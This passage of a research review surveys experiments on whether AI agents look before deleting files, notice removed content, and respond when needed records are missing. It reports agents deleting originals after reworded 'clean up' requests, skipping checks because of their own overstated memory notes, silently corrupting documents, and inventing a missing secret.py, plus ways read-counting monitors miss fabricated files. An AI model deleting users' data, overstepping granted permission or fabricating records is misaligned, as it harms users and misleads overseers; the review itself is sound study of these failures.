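Someone would then have to record, for each loss, whether any sign of it reached the agent before its final message and what the agent did next. Two people should do this independently, keep unclear cases in the totals, and separate accidents from attacks. They should also record the model where possible. Wang and colleagues note that public reports seldom name it, so a share calculated from two years of reports combines models of very different ability. Reports of deleted files continued after the study's last ones in March 2026.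 Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux in July on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files.

Some losses would not be apparent even from complete logs. If the session in the log folder example had ended before the agent formed its theory of the crash, the agent would never have looked for the record, and the log would show only that it cleared a full disk and then passed its tests.

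## Experiments on whether models look before they act

Researchers who build a test task know what is hidden in it and how much it matters, so they can count how often a model looks before acting. Most of these experiments use games or questions, where a model that makes a mistake loses a turn or some points, and very few involve deleting files. The games and questions test how well models weigh looking against acting, but not how often an agent would open a directory such as `logs/old` before clearing it.

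### Questions and shots in Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) turned the board game Battleship into a test of this choice. A captain faces an eight-by-eight grid with hidden ships. On each turn, the captain either fires at a tile or asks a yes-or-no question of a partner who sees the whole board. The captain gets at most 40 shots and 15 questions per game. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and the pairs that asked more questions tended to aim better.

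Three models then played captain on the same 18 boards, three times each, with GPT-5 as the partner. As captain, GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game, as people did, and saved some for later turns. GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, asked 14 or 15 but got less out of them than people did, and Llama-4-Scout tended to use all of its questions early. The captain could already have worked out the answers to about 19 percent of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 15 percent of GPT-4o's. On a targeting score from 0 to 1, Llama-4-Scout got 0.367, GPT-4o 0.450 and GPT-5 0.716.

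Grand and colleagues then had a program do the weighing. It generates many boards that fit everything the captain knows, and runs each question the model proposes on all of them. If the answer is yes on a share $p$ of the boards, and the partner answers wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected information in bits is

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H_b\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p\big) - H_b(\varepsilon),$$

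where $H_b$ measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, a question with even odds is worth 0.53 bits. A question whose answer is 95 percent likely to be "no" is worth only 0.12.

Choosing better questions this way raised the two weaker models' targeting scores by less than 0.03. They got more informative answers but still fired at poor tiles. Performance improved much more when the program also picked the tile most likely to hold a ship and decided when to ask. The program asks only if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, is higher than the current chance. With all of this help, Llama-4-Scout's score rose to 0.764, and its win rate against the human players rose from 8 to 82 percent. It beat GPT-5 in 67 percent of comparisons at about 1 percent of the cost. GPT-5 gained little from the better questions and tiles, perhaps because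 it was already reasoning in a similar way.

A model can therefore have the information it needs and still act badly. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports extreme cases of this in a small maze game. In three of the failures it describes, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, walked into a wall. When asked separately, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked, so another look at the maze would not have helped.

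Two features of Battleship limit how far the results apply to deletion. A miss uses up one shot but still reveals a tile, whereas deleting a folder reveals almost nothing about what was in it. The program can also generate possible boards because the rules define them. No such rules exist for what forty log files might contain, and Grand and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a model of the possible worlds.

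### Acting without a readable task

A Battleship captain is reminded on every turn that it can ask a question, but an agent in the middle of a job may never consider whether it knows enough to continue. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this using moments from real runs in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the earlier actions, the current observation and the available actions unchanged. In the prompt, they told the model to think first and explicitly allowed it to reply with a question.

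All five models often acted anyway. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained an action and not a request for the task.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |

Some responses stated that the task was missing and then acted regardless.

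These percentages overstate how reckless the models were. They weight every action equally, so walking to a shelf counts as much as buying a product. The next step is also sometimes a reasonable guess from the history, since an agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf was probably going to put it there.

In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 percent of responses when the context suggested a concrete next step, but in only 28.9 percent when it still had to choose an object, place or procedure. The model was willing to ask, but hardly ever did when the next step seemed obvious. A full disk and a folder called `old` also suggest an obvious next step, which is to delete the folder, but nobody has run this test on deletions.

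Liu and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training on recorded examples, in which the context alone often predicts the next action. As they fine-tuned seven models on such recordings, the models paid less attention to the words of the task and more to the current observation. When the researchers substituted a task that made the recorded action wrong, later versions generally repeated that action more often than earlier ones. One model, trained to restate the task first, correctly wrote that it should put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Training can also weaken the habit. Adding a penalty for ignoring changes to the task raised the average success of Qwen3-8B in unfamiliar settings from 42.5 to 47.6 percent.

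### Too little inspection and too much

In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on tasks that require it to gather information before committing to a decision. They took mathematical problems with known best answers, such as how much stock to order each week, and turned each one into a small simulated business. The model uses tools to find the figures and make decisions, many of which can't be undone.

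In one example, a shop has to stock its shelves over seven periods from a single budget. The untrained model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote that it needed to check the items' true profits. It checked four of the eight items, started buying, and ran out of money before the most valuable item reached its peak, scoring 0. After training, the model checked all eight, planned for all seven periods, and scored 1.

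In another example, each inspection has a cost. After two cheap inspections, the untrained model had found the option it would eventually choose, but it went on to inspect all 14, at a total cost of 134. The option was worth 93, so the model lost about 41. The trained model chose the same option but stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and came out 66 ahead.

Shen and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common either mistake is. Their averages do suggest that training helped less with knowing when to stop. The mean score rose from 0.117 to 0.843 on the shelf-stocking problems, but only from 0.310 to 0.376 on the problems with a charge for each inspection, although a perfect score on those would require hindsight.

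Missing information was also a smaller obstacle for the untrained model than carrying out a plan over many steps, which caused most of its trouble. Across five kinds of problem, it scored 0.962 when it got the whole problem in writing and only had to answer. It scored 0.231 when it had all the figures but had to act step by step, and 0.204 when it also had to find the figures. After training, the three scores were 0.992, 0.875 and 0.815. An agent that learned to open every log before deleting it might still fail to connect what it read to a step twenty commands later.

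### Requests to tidy up

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines cases closer to real destruction. It studies computer-use agents, which operate a desktop computer much as a person would. The experiments started with ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark for such agents. A language model reworded each request slightly, observed what the agent did, and reworded it again, up to ten times, until the agent caused harm. Other models checked that each new wording still sounded natural and didn't ask for the harm.

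One request was to combine two spreadsheets on the desktop into a single file and "then clean up the Desktop". The agent made the new file and deleted both originals. Phrases such as "only the final version" and "don't leave extras" had similar effects. People confirmed 87 cases in which such rewording led Claude Opus 4.5 to cause some kind of harm. In 31 of them, the agent deleted or overwrote originals to leave a tidy result. In 6 more, it cleared an area because the request required it to be clean before the next step. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a similar group made up 100 of 437 cases, most of which only an automatic judge had assessed. When people checked a sample of that judge's positive findings, they upheld about 80 percent.

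The original wording serves as the comparison. For Haiku, the researchers kept only tasks whose original request had caused no harm in five runs, so the new wording probably caused the harm. They also reran 152 of Haiku's harmful cases five times each, and the agent did harm again in 57.6 percent of the runs. The system searched for wordings that would go wrong, and it usually had to revise its first attempt before it found one, so the result of 31 out of 87 doesn't show how often clean-up requests in general end in lost files.

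The agent had to read both spreadsheets to merge them, so looking first would not have saved them. It knew what they contained but treated them as no longer needed once the new file existed. The user's words seem to have changed how much the agent thought the files were worth. Making a copy or asking what "clean up" covered would have prevented the loss.

Other cases are more debatable. One user asked Haiku to clean up "any untracked files and build artifacts" before publishing a project, and the agent ran a Git command that removed files nobody could recover. The user had arguably asked for the deletion, though probably without realising that some of the files existed nowhere else. A list of the files would have been useful before the command ran.

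### A remembered permission to skip checks

The wording that makes an agent careless can also come from an earlier session, because many agents now keep notes about a user's preferences and load them into later sessions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models carry out 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time the model asked for confirmation, the user objected with a remark like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions.

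The researchers then gave the notes to the same model in a new session with a much riskier task, such as changing where a company sends its payments. In 200 scenarios, an inspection would reveal a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In another 100, the model could find the problem by running a check itself. All the actions were irreversible in the simulation.

Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1 percent of the time. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 did so 66 to 81 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 35 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the type of scenario. Notes from coding chores affected behavior on everyday tasks about as much as on coding tasks.

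A user who says there is no need to ask has given some kind of permission, so how far the model was wrong not to ask is debatable. But that permission doesn't excuse skipping checks the model could have run by itself without interrupting anyone. Sonnet 4.6 skipped those checks in 66 percent of the coding scenarios. When the user had only said to "prioritize speed here", the resulting notes led it to skip them in 72 percent.

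Part of the problem is that the models' notes often overstate the permission users gave. Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions, and ended it with "Just proceed." Of 599 notes about permission, 93 percent were broader than what the user had said. More careful notes would not fix the problem completely. When the two models had the original conversation instead of a note, they still applied the permission too widely and acted unsafely in 10 to 60 percent of cases.

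The rate of under 1 percent without notes is good evidence that current models can check before a serious step. It is weaker evidence that they would check before clearing the log folder. A model that rated the stakes from 1 to 10 gave the risky scenarios a median of 9 and the original chores a median of 2. Clearing old logs looks like one of the chores, even when its consequences are those of a riskier task.

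Another set of scenarios resembles the log folder more closely. In 47 of them, the agent had to carry out a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, and one item in the batch was harmful. Sonnet 4.6 went ahead in about 83 percent of these cases, whether it had a note or the original conversation. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, went ahead in 33 percent with no memory and in 63 percent with a note. A harmful item is evidently easier to miss among many acceptable ones, as one important log would be among thirty-nine routine ones. The researchers designed these short simulated tasks to bring out harm, so the percentages don't predict how often it happens to real users.

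### Calculating what a question is worth

The Battleship program checks whether an answer would improve the next shot. Two other methods apply the value of information to a wider range of tasks.

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model assigns probabilities to what the user might want and proposes several questions. For each question, it estimates how each possible answer would change those probabilities. The agent asks the best question if the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. The researchers tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task.

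The method did especially well when stakes varied. In one test, naming the right animal earned 1 point and naming the right disease earned 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14. The best of the confidence rules, which had the agent keep asking until it was 90 percent confident, scored 11.49. An agent following such a rule needs the same confidence to name an animal as to name a disease. If it used the rule to decide when to delete files, it would be equally careful with a cache and with the only copy of a crash log.

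Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a similar method on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone who wants non-dairy milk but hasn't mentioned it. Given examples of other users' preferences, their agent satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the hidden preferences. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Even an agent that always asked scored about 6 points lower than theirs.

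More reasoning did not replace the calculation. On a separate test with ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4-mini without the method asked very few clarifying questions once its reasoning effort was above the low setting. It seems to have spent the extra effort improving its answer to its own reading of the question. If the same is true of agents working with files, giving an agent more time to think before a command may not make it more likely to look first.

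The method also asked fewer questions, and needed fewer exchanges overall, in a version where the user could correct a wrong answer, because acting and being corrected often took no more effort than asking. A correction can't restore a deleted file that has no copy, so an agent that realistically weighed the harm of each mistake should check more before `rm` than before an edit that Git can undo.

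Both methods need someone to score how bad each mistake would be, and in these experiments the researchers supplied the scores or a way to estimate them. The model must also consider the dangerous possibility. For the ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the model keep only five guesses about what the user meant. If a folder has a 1 percent chance of mattering, five random draws from that belief would all treat it as worthless about 95 percent of the time, and the calculated value of looking would be zero. A model that writes its own list could deliberately include an unlikely but harmful case, such as a log with the only copy of a crashing record, but neither study tested whether it would.

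## Experiments on noticing that something has been removed

An agent that didn't look before a destructive step can still limit the damage if it notices afterwards that something is missing. Researchers have mostly tested an easy case, where the model still has the complete version and someone asks it directly what is missing. The agent that cleared `logs/old` no longer had the complete version, and nobody asked it what was missing.

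### Comparing a text with a shortened copy

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested 14 models on omissions, meaning things that were in a text and are no longer there. They used poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, lists of numbers, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Each of the 4,302 test items follows the same steps:

1. The researchers remove about a tenth of the lines and close the gaps.
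2. They give the model the original, followed by the shortened copy. With poems, the prompt describes the copy as a student's recitation.
3. They ask the model to list the missing lines and nothing else.
4. A program compares the answer with the lines they removed.

The score, called F1, combines precision $P$, the share of the listed lines that were really missing, with recall $R$, the share of the missing lines that the model listed:

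$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that copied out the whole original would have a recall of 1 but a precision of about 0.1, which gives a score of about 18 out of 100.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 |
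| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

Mixtral scored lower on the poems than it would have by copying them out. The best models did well on numbers and fairly well on poems, but none scored above 40 on pull requests, the closest of the three to a coding agent's daily work. The two texts together average only about 5,000 tokens, so very long contexts don't explain the low scores. Extra reasoning helped a little, raising Gemini's average from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude's from 66.9 to 69.6, but the models wrote about 8,000 more tokens per item, which is longer than both texts combined.

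Models are much better at finding additions than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from the Harry Potter books at the same rate as they had removed lines, three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on pull requests. The same models scored 56.9 percent lower on average at finding omissions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a poem even to a reader who has never seen the original. Lines from another poem by the same poet would have been a stricter control.

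A further test varied the share of missing lines from none to half. Models generally did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially with poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suspect that several missing lines in a row are easier to list, because the model can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that survives. The scoring probably contributes too, since a model that finds every missing line but also lists ten wrong ones scores 98 if 250 lines are missing and only 50 if 5 are. Noticing the loss of one file from a large project is at the hard end of this range.

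The order of the prompt also mattered. When the instructions came after the two texts instead of before them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8 to 66.1, though scores on pull requests hardly changed. Agents usually face the worse order, because they often read a file long before they know what they will need to check about it.

### Why a gap is hard to find

Fu and colleagues then put the marker "missing line" wherever they had removed a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. Using a row of underlines as the marker also helped, but less.

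They suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which most language models use their context. To produce each word, the model compares its current position with earlier positions in the text and draws most on those that match best. A removed line has no position in the copy, so the model has nothing to match until the marker restores one.

The improvement fits this hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would make the task easier for a person too. And a gap does leave a trace that attention could use, because lines separated in the original are adjacent in the copy.

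Newer scores make a fixed limit of attention less likely. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for describing a test precisely enough for an AI agent to write the code to rerun it. In two such reruns of AbsenceBench, Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. On pull requests it scored 23.4 in one rerun and 44.7 in the other. Both used the same model, so how the agent wrote the test may account for much of that difference. In June 2026, the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 2025 models at the top, so it gives no scores for current ones.

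An agent with a shell doesn't need to make this comparison by reading. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program can solve every item. The standard command `diff` prints the lines in which two files differ, but it needs both files.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. In three published audits, omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the scribes' errors. The usual automatic check is a judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can find omissions.

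This task is harder than *AbsenceBench* because a note is a rewritten summary of a conversation, so the two can't be compared line by line. The researchers listed the facts in each transcript and prepared a clean note that recorded them. They then made 293 copies that each lacked one fact, such as an allergy, and 202 copies that each had one added or altered statement. Removing a fact was difficult because notes often state the same thing twice, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the researchers' checks.

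The experiment used eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether the prompt also asked about missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged once or eight times. A judge's accuracy was the percentage of pairs in which it rated the flawed note below the clean version, with ties counting half, so guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy was 79 to 94 percent when the flaw was a false statement, but only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission.

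In practice, a judge has no complete version of the same note to compare with. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged about 40 percent of the notes with an omission, but also about a third of the complete ones. Rewording the instructions, taking more votes and having a program search for better prompts all failed to produce a usable check.

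Fox and colleagues explain this much as Fu and colleagues do. The judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but when something is omitted it has no sentence to start from. Placeholders can't help here, because anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the omission.

### Turning one open question into many closed ones

The remedy replaces the question "is anything missing?" with questions about particular facts. One model call reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. Another removes weak entries and grades the rest by how serious their absence would be. The judge then records whether each fact is in the note, and the method flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

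The automatic prompt search had also found a prompt that has the model list the facts and check them in a single call. This prompt failed at first because the researchers had not given the model room to reason. It worked once they did.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge with an open question | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and check in separate calls | 24.6% | 2.7% |
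| List and check in one call, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate calls caught 39.7 percent of the critical omissions, and the single call caught 58.9 percent. The separate calls cost about 45 cents per note and name the missing fact. The single call costs under 5 cents but gives only a score, so someone has to reread the note to find out what is wrong.

Giving the judge a list of facts helped less than also having it check each fact separately. On a held-out part of the data, an ordinary judge got 57.0 percent of the omission pairs right. With the list, it got 63.4 percent when it still gave one overall score and 78.6 percent when it checked each fact separately.

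Averaging the separate answers also loses much of the gain, because one absent fact among 38 barely changes the average. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging notes by their average caught 7.6 percent of the incomplete notes, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6 percent. An agent would make the same mistake if it checked forty log files and concluded that 97.5 percent were intact, when the missing one held the record that caused the crash.

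The researchers' test could favor the method, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. They answer that a cruder procedure with entirely different prompts was about as good at telling flawed notes from clean ones. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the method every time. But the physician was one of the authors, and ten notes is a small sample.

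Results on real notes are a stronger reason for caution. Fox and colleagues used 261 notes from *One note in three* (2026), their companion audit of three commercial scribes. With the original settings, the separate calls flagged 51.7 percent of the notes with a known omission and 22.4 percent of those without a verified error. The single call flagged 85.1 and 44.2 percent, respectively. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the audit missed. After the researchers adjusted its threshold, the single call flagged 32.2 percent of the incomplete notes and 5.2 percent of the others, compared with 29.9 and 9.8 percent for the ordinary judge, so the remedy mostly reduced false alarms.

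How often ordinary judges miss omissions also varies by model. A judge from Google's Gemini family, asked only to score accuracy and completeness, flagged about 20 percent of the incomplete notes and less than 4 percent of the clean ones. It was still much better at finding false statements. The main tests didn't let the judges reason, but the Gemini model can't run without reasoning, so either the model or the reasoning could explain the improvement.

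Neither remedy works when the removed fact still appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the separate calls flagged none and the single call flagged 4. Although a judge could reasonably say that nothing is missing from these notes, in most of them the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a doctor looking for the examination findings, for example, might not see it.

### Documents that models damage as they edit

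In both of these studies, researchers removed the information. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured what models remove by themselves. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 kinds of work, including accounts, recipes, music notation and program code.

Each test is a round trip. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in order of date. A perfect model would recover the original, so the researchers can score the result without writing out the correct answer to each edit. After $k$ edits, or $k/2$ round trips, the score is

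$$\mathrm{RS@}k(s) = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

where $s$ is the original and $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the document the model has ended up with. The measure of similarity depends on the kind of document. For a recipe, ingredients and steps count for 40 percent each and tips for 20 percent, and a change from 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms costs nothing.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
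|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

By the end, the three strongest models had lost an average of 25 percent of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about half. Most of the damage came from a few large losses. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for 81 to 86 percent of the strongest models' total loss, and 62 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no such round trip at all. A user could therefore check a few edits, find no faults, and still receive a badly damaged document.

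Laban and colleagues separated deletion from alteration by counting the items in each document. Suppose a ledger has 40 entries, the model returns 38, and the score is 0.80. The two missing entries account for 0.05 of the 0.20 lost, and errors in the remaining entries account for 0.15. By this measure, deletion caused 22 to 27 percent of the damage for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 70 to 73 percent for the much weaker GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano. If the share for Opus holds across all the documents, Opus deleted about 6 or 7 percent of their content and altered about 20 percent.

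This method can undercount deletions. If a model drops one entry and invents another, the total stays the same, so the loss is counted as an alteration. When the researchers labelled individual failures, deletions made up 28 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 35 percent of failures across all models. A replaced entry is also harder to notice because the document doesn't get shorter.

Four OpenAI models scored about 6 points lower on average when they had tools to read and write files and run code than when they wrote out the new documents. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, fell from 71.5 to 68.3. It used code to edit in only 45 percent of cases and often wrote files out itself, which gave it more chances to drop something.

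Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) responds to the discussion that followed. It describes the benchmark as a deliberate stress test and the harness as simplified. It adds that production systems can reduce the damage by checking results and using specialised tools, but it doesn't measure by how much. It also reports that Python code lost less than 1 percent on average. For coding agents, this kind of damage is therefore a smaller risk in source files than in the notes, tables and other documents around them.

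The models in the study date from March 2026 or earlier. The score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and the versions tested are only 16 months apart, so current models may do considerably better.

DELEGATE-52 measures loss but not whether the models notice it. Its design does, however, separate the chance to notice during an edit from the chance to notice afterward. During the edit that drops two ledger entries, the model has the full ledger in its context and could count the entries before finishing. In the next session, it receives a ledger with 38 entries and no sign that there were ever 40.

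### When no original is left

An agent that has erased its only copy is in the same position as that later session. Fu and colleagues warn that giving models both versions probably overstates how well they would do in realistic settings. They also tell the model in the prompt that lines may be missing, whereas an agent in the middle of a job has to think of checking on its own.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) comes closer to this situation, using photographs. The researchers edited an essential part of an object out of each one and asked ten models that can read images whether the part was there. The models often reported it as visible, probably because objects of that kind nearly always have the part and the models answered from expectation. Expectation would mislead an agent that had cleared `logs/old` in a different way, because most projects have no such folder and a project without one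 looks complete.

Sometimes what remains shows that something is missing. Some of the number lists in *AbsenceBench* rise in equal steps, so a reader who sees 117, 125, 129 and 133 can tell without the original that 121 is missing. An agent could detect a single deleted log file in the same way if the file names were numbered, but the numbering wouldn't help if the whole folder were gone.

Listing and checking could help an agent more, but the agent needs something to make the list from. Fox and colleagues' judges still had the transcript. An agent could list the important contents of a folder before deleting it, but that requires looking inside first, which the agent tends to skip. A harness that reported file changes could supply the names of the deleted files, but not their contents.

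After the deletion, the agent can still use the task to list the evidence it needs. To explain a crash, it will probably need the error message, the version of the code that was running, and the input that caused the crash. If it immediately checked whether it could still read each of these, it would discover about twenty steps earlier than in the original example that the input was missing. It would then have more time to look for a backup or tell the user before it had any reason to invent a record.

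The agent would have to check whether it has the record itself. If it checked only for information about the crashing input, it might find "mostly malformed dates" in its summary and conclude that nothing was missing.

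## Experiments in which a needed file or record is missing

An agent that hasn't noticed a loss may still encounter it when a later step needs the missing contents. It can then report that they are gone, look for them elsewhere or make them up. In several experiments that put agents in this position, some models stopped every time and others never did.

### Eight missing numbers

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, built a small programming project from eight independent groups of files. In each group, a file called `secret.py` holds a random whole number, and three other files depend on it. The agent has to write the correct values directly into those three files, because the task forbids code that fetches the number from `secret.py`. Each group has four tests, for a total of 32.

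The researchers removed the number from some of the groups before the agent started. In some trials they deleted `secret.py`, and in others they overwrote it with a stub of exactly the same length that defined nothing.

The researchers also closed off other ways to get the numbers. The agent never saw the tests, which contain the expected values. All eight numbers were different, and each was too large for the agent to confuse with a group's number. They picked the affected groups at random, because an agent working through the project in order might otherwise meet two broken groups, assume the rest were broken too, and stop.

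| Numbers removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, file replaced by a stub | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Tests passed, file deleted | not run | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Each figure is the median of six trials, and each missing number lowered the median by exactly four tests. A separate set of 30 trials gave averages of 32.0, 24.0, 16.7, 8.0 and 0.0.

The design makes a straight line likely, since nobody can guess a random number and the groups don't depend on each other. The result shows that a gap in one group didn't usually spoil the agent's work on the others, but it can't show how the agent reacted to the gap. An agent that invents a number passes the same tests as one that leaves a blank, or one that reports the loss and completes the other groups. So the equal scores for stubs and deletions don't mean that agents notice both equally well.

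Extra effort didn't make up for missing numbers. In a comparison of five combinations of model and harness, each passed about half the tests when four of the eight numbers were missing and none of them when all eight were. With nothing missing, Anthropic's small model Haiku and its larger model Opus both got perfect scores, but Haiku processed 5.7 million input tokens and Opus only 459,000.

When the researchers put the needed number in the prompt, followed by up to 128,000 characters of filler, Anthropic's Sonnet completed all 24 tasks at every filler length. Without the number, it completed none. So if an agent reads a log before deleting it, the amount of text that follows is unlikely on its own to stop the agent from using the log, as long as compaction hasn't removed the log from its context.

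Overwriting can also leave something plausible but out of date, as happened in the Cursor incident. In a similar experiment, agents did worse with an outdated coding standard than with none. They wrote code in a project that contained a written standard, existing code, or both. They made the better choice in every decision when the standard was correct, in 33 percent when they had only good code to imitate, and in none when the standard demanded the worse form.

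### Which agents said they were stuck

To study how agents react to a missing file, Mohammadi and colleagues deleted all eight `secret.py` files. They then searched each agent's final message for a statement that the agent was blocked or a request for the missing value, and checked whether the agent had created its own `secret.py`.

| Model and harness | Said it was blocked | Created the missing file | Carried on in another way |
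|---|---|---|---|
| Opus in Claude Code | 8 of 8 trials | none | none |
| Fable in Claude Code | 6 of 8 trials | none | 2 |
| Sonnet in Claude Code | 2 of 8 trials | none | 6 |
| Haiku in Claude Code | 1 of 8 trials | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 0 of 8 trials | none | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 in OpenCode | 0 of 6 trials | none | 6 |
| Total | 17 of 46 trials | 3 | 26 |

The overall rate of 37 percent depends on which models the researchers included, so the range is more informative. The four Anthropic models ran in the same harness, so the drop from eight out of eight to one out of eight must come from the models or from chance. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 each ran in only one harness, so their zeros could come from either the model or the harness.

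The GLM-5.2 result needs particular caution. The researchers left OpenCode out of another experiment because it looked for its task in the wrong folder when they ran it in an isolated copy of the project. These six trials seem to have used the same kind of copy, and the paper doesn't say whether the fault recurred.

Eight trials are also too few to rule out luck. An agent that stops two times in three would stop in all eight trials in about 4 percent of such experiments. Haiku's rate is more certain because the model reported being blocked in 13.5 percent of a separate set of 96 trials, in which `secret.py` contained a placeholder. In half of those trials, the placeholder included a note that the value was missing because of an experiment, but this made no detectable difference.

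Not all of the 26 agents that "carried on" were dishonest. Some agents in the study left placeholders, some made up numbers, and some searched the rest of the project. An agent that finished the job with a clearly labelled guess would probably also count as having carried on. In a related comparison with all eight numbers missing, about 60 percent of trials contained no edit to score. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that a missing fact leads to wrong work rather than no work.

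### Why a count of file reads misses the gap

A harness could try to catch such gaps by checking whether an agent has read what it needs before it writes. Mohammadi and colleagues had developed a score for this. For an edit to a file $f$, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{|N(f) \cap R|}{|N(f)|},$$

where $N(f)$ is the set of files related to $f$, and $R$ is the set of files the agent read during a fixed number of preceding steps. A score of 1 means that the agent had recently read all the related files.

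With every `secret.py` deleted, the score was a perfect 1 because agents had created the missing files themselves and the score counted these as sources. It fell to 0 when the researchers excluded files the agents had written.

Counting reads is also misleading. Agents read the files in question more often as the researchers removed more of the numbers, from 5.5 times to 10 to 13. Counting reads therefore makes an agent that keeps returning to a useless file look unusually thorough. A monitor that counts reads also misses individual edits when an agent makes them through a script, because the log then contains only the one command.

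Monitors of this kind can raise false alarms too, since a model may have learned a fact in training and not need to read it. In 124 runs of a simulation, every fact was available from either training or a read, but a monitor that tracked only the reads reported missing facts in 119 of them.

In the log folder example, an agent might write a made-up `crash_record.json`, open it, and then write a test that uses it. A monitor would show that the agent read the file before using it. To catch the fabrication, the monitor would have to track whether the agent created the file, or compare its contents with something the agent didn't write.

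### Invented flights and invented packages

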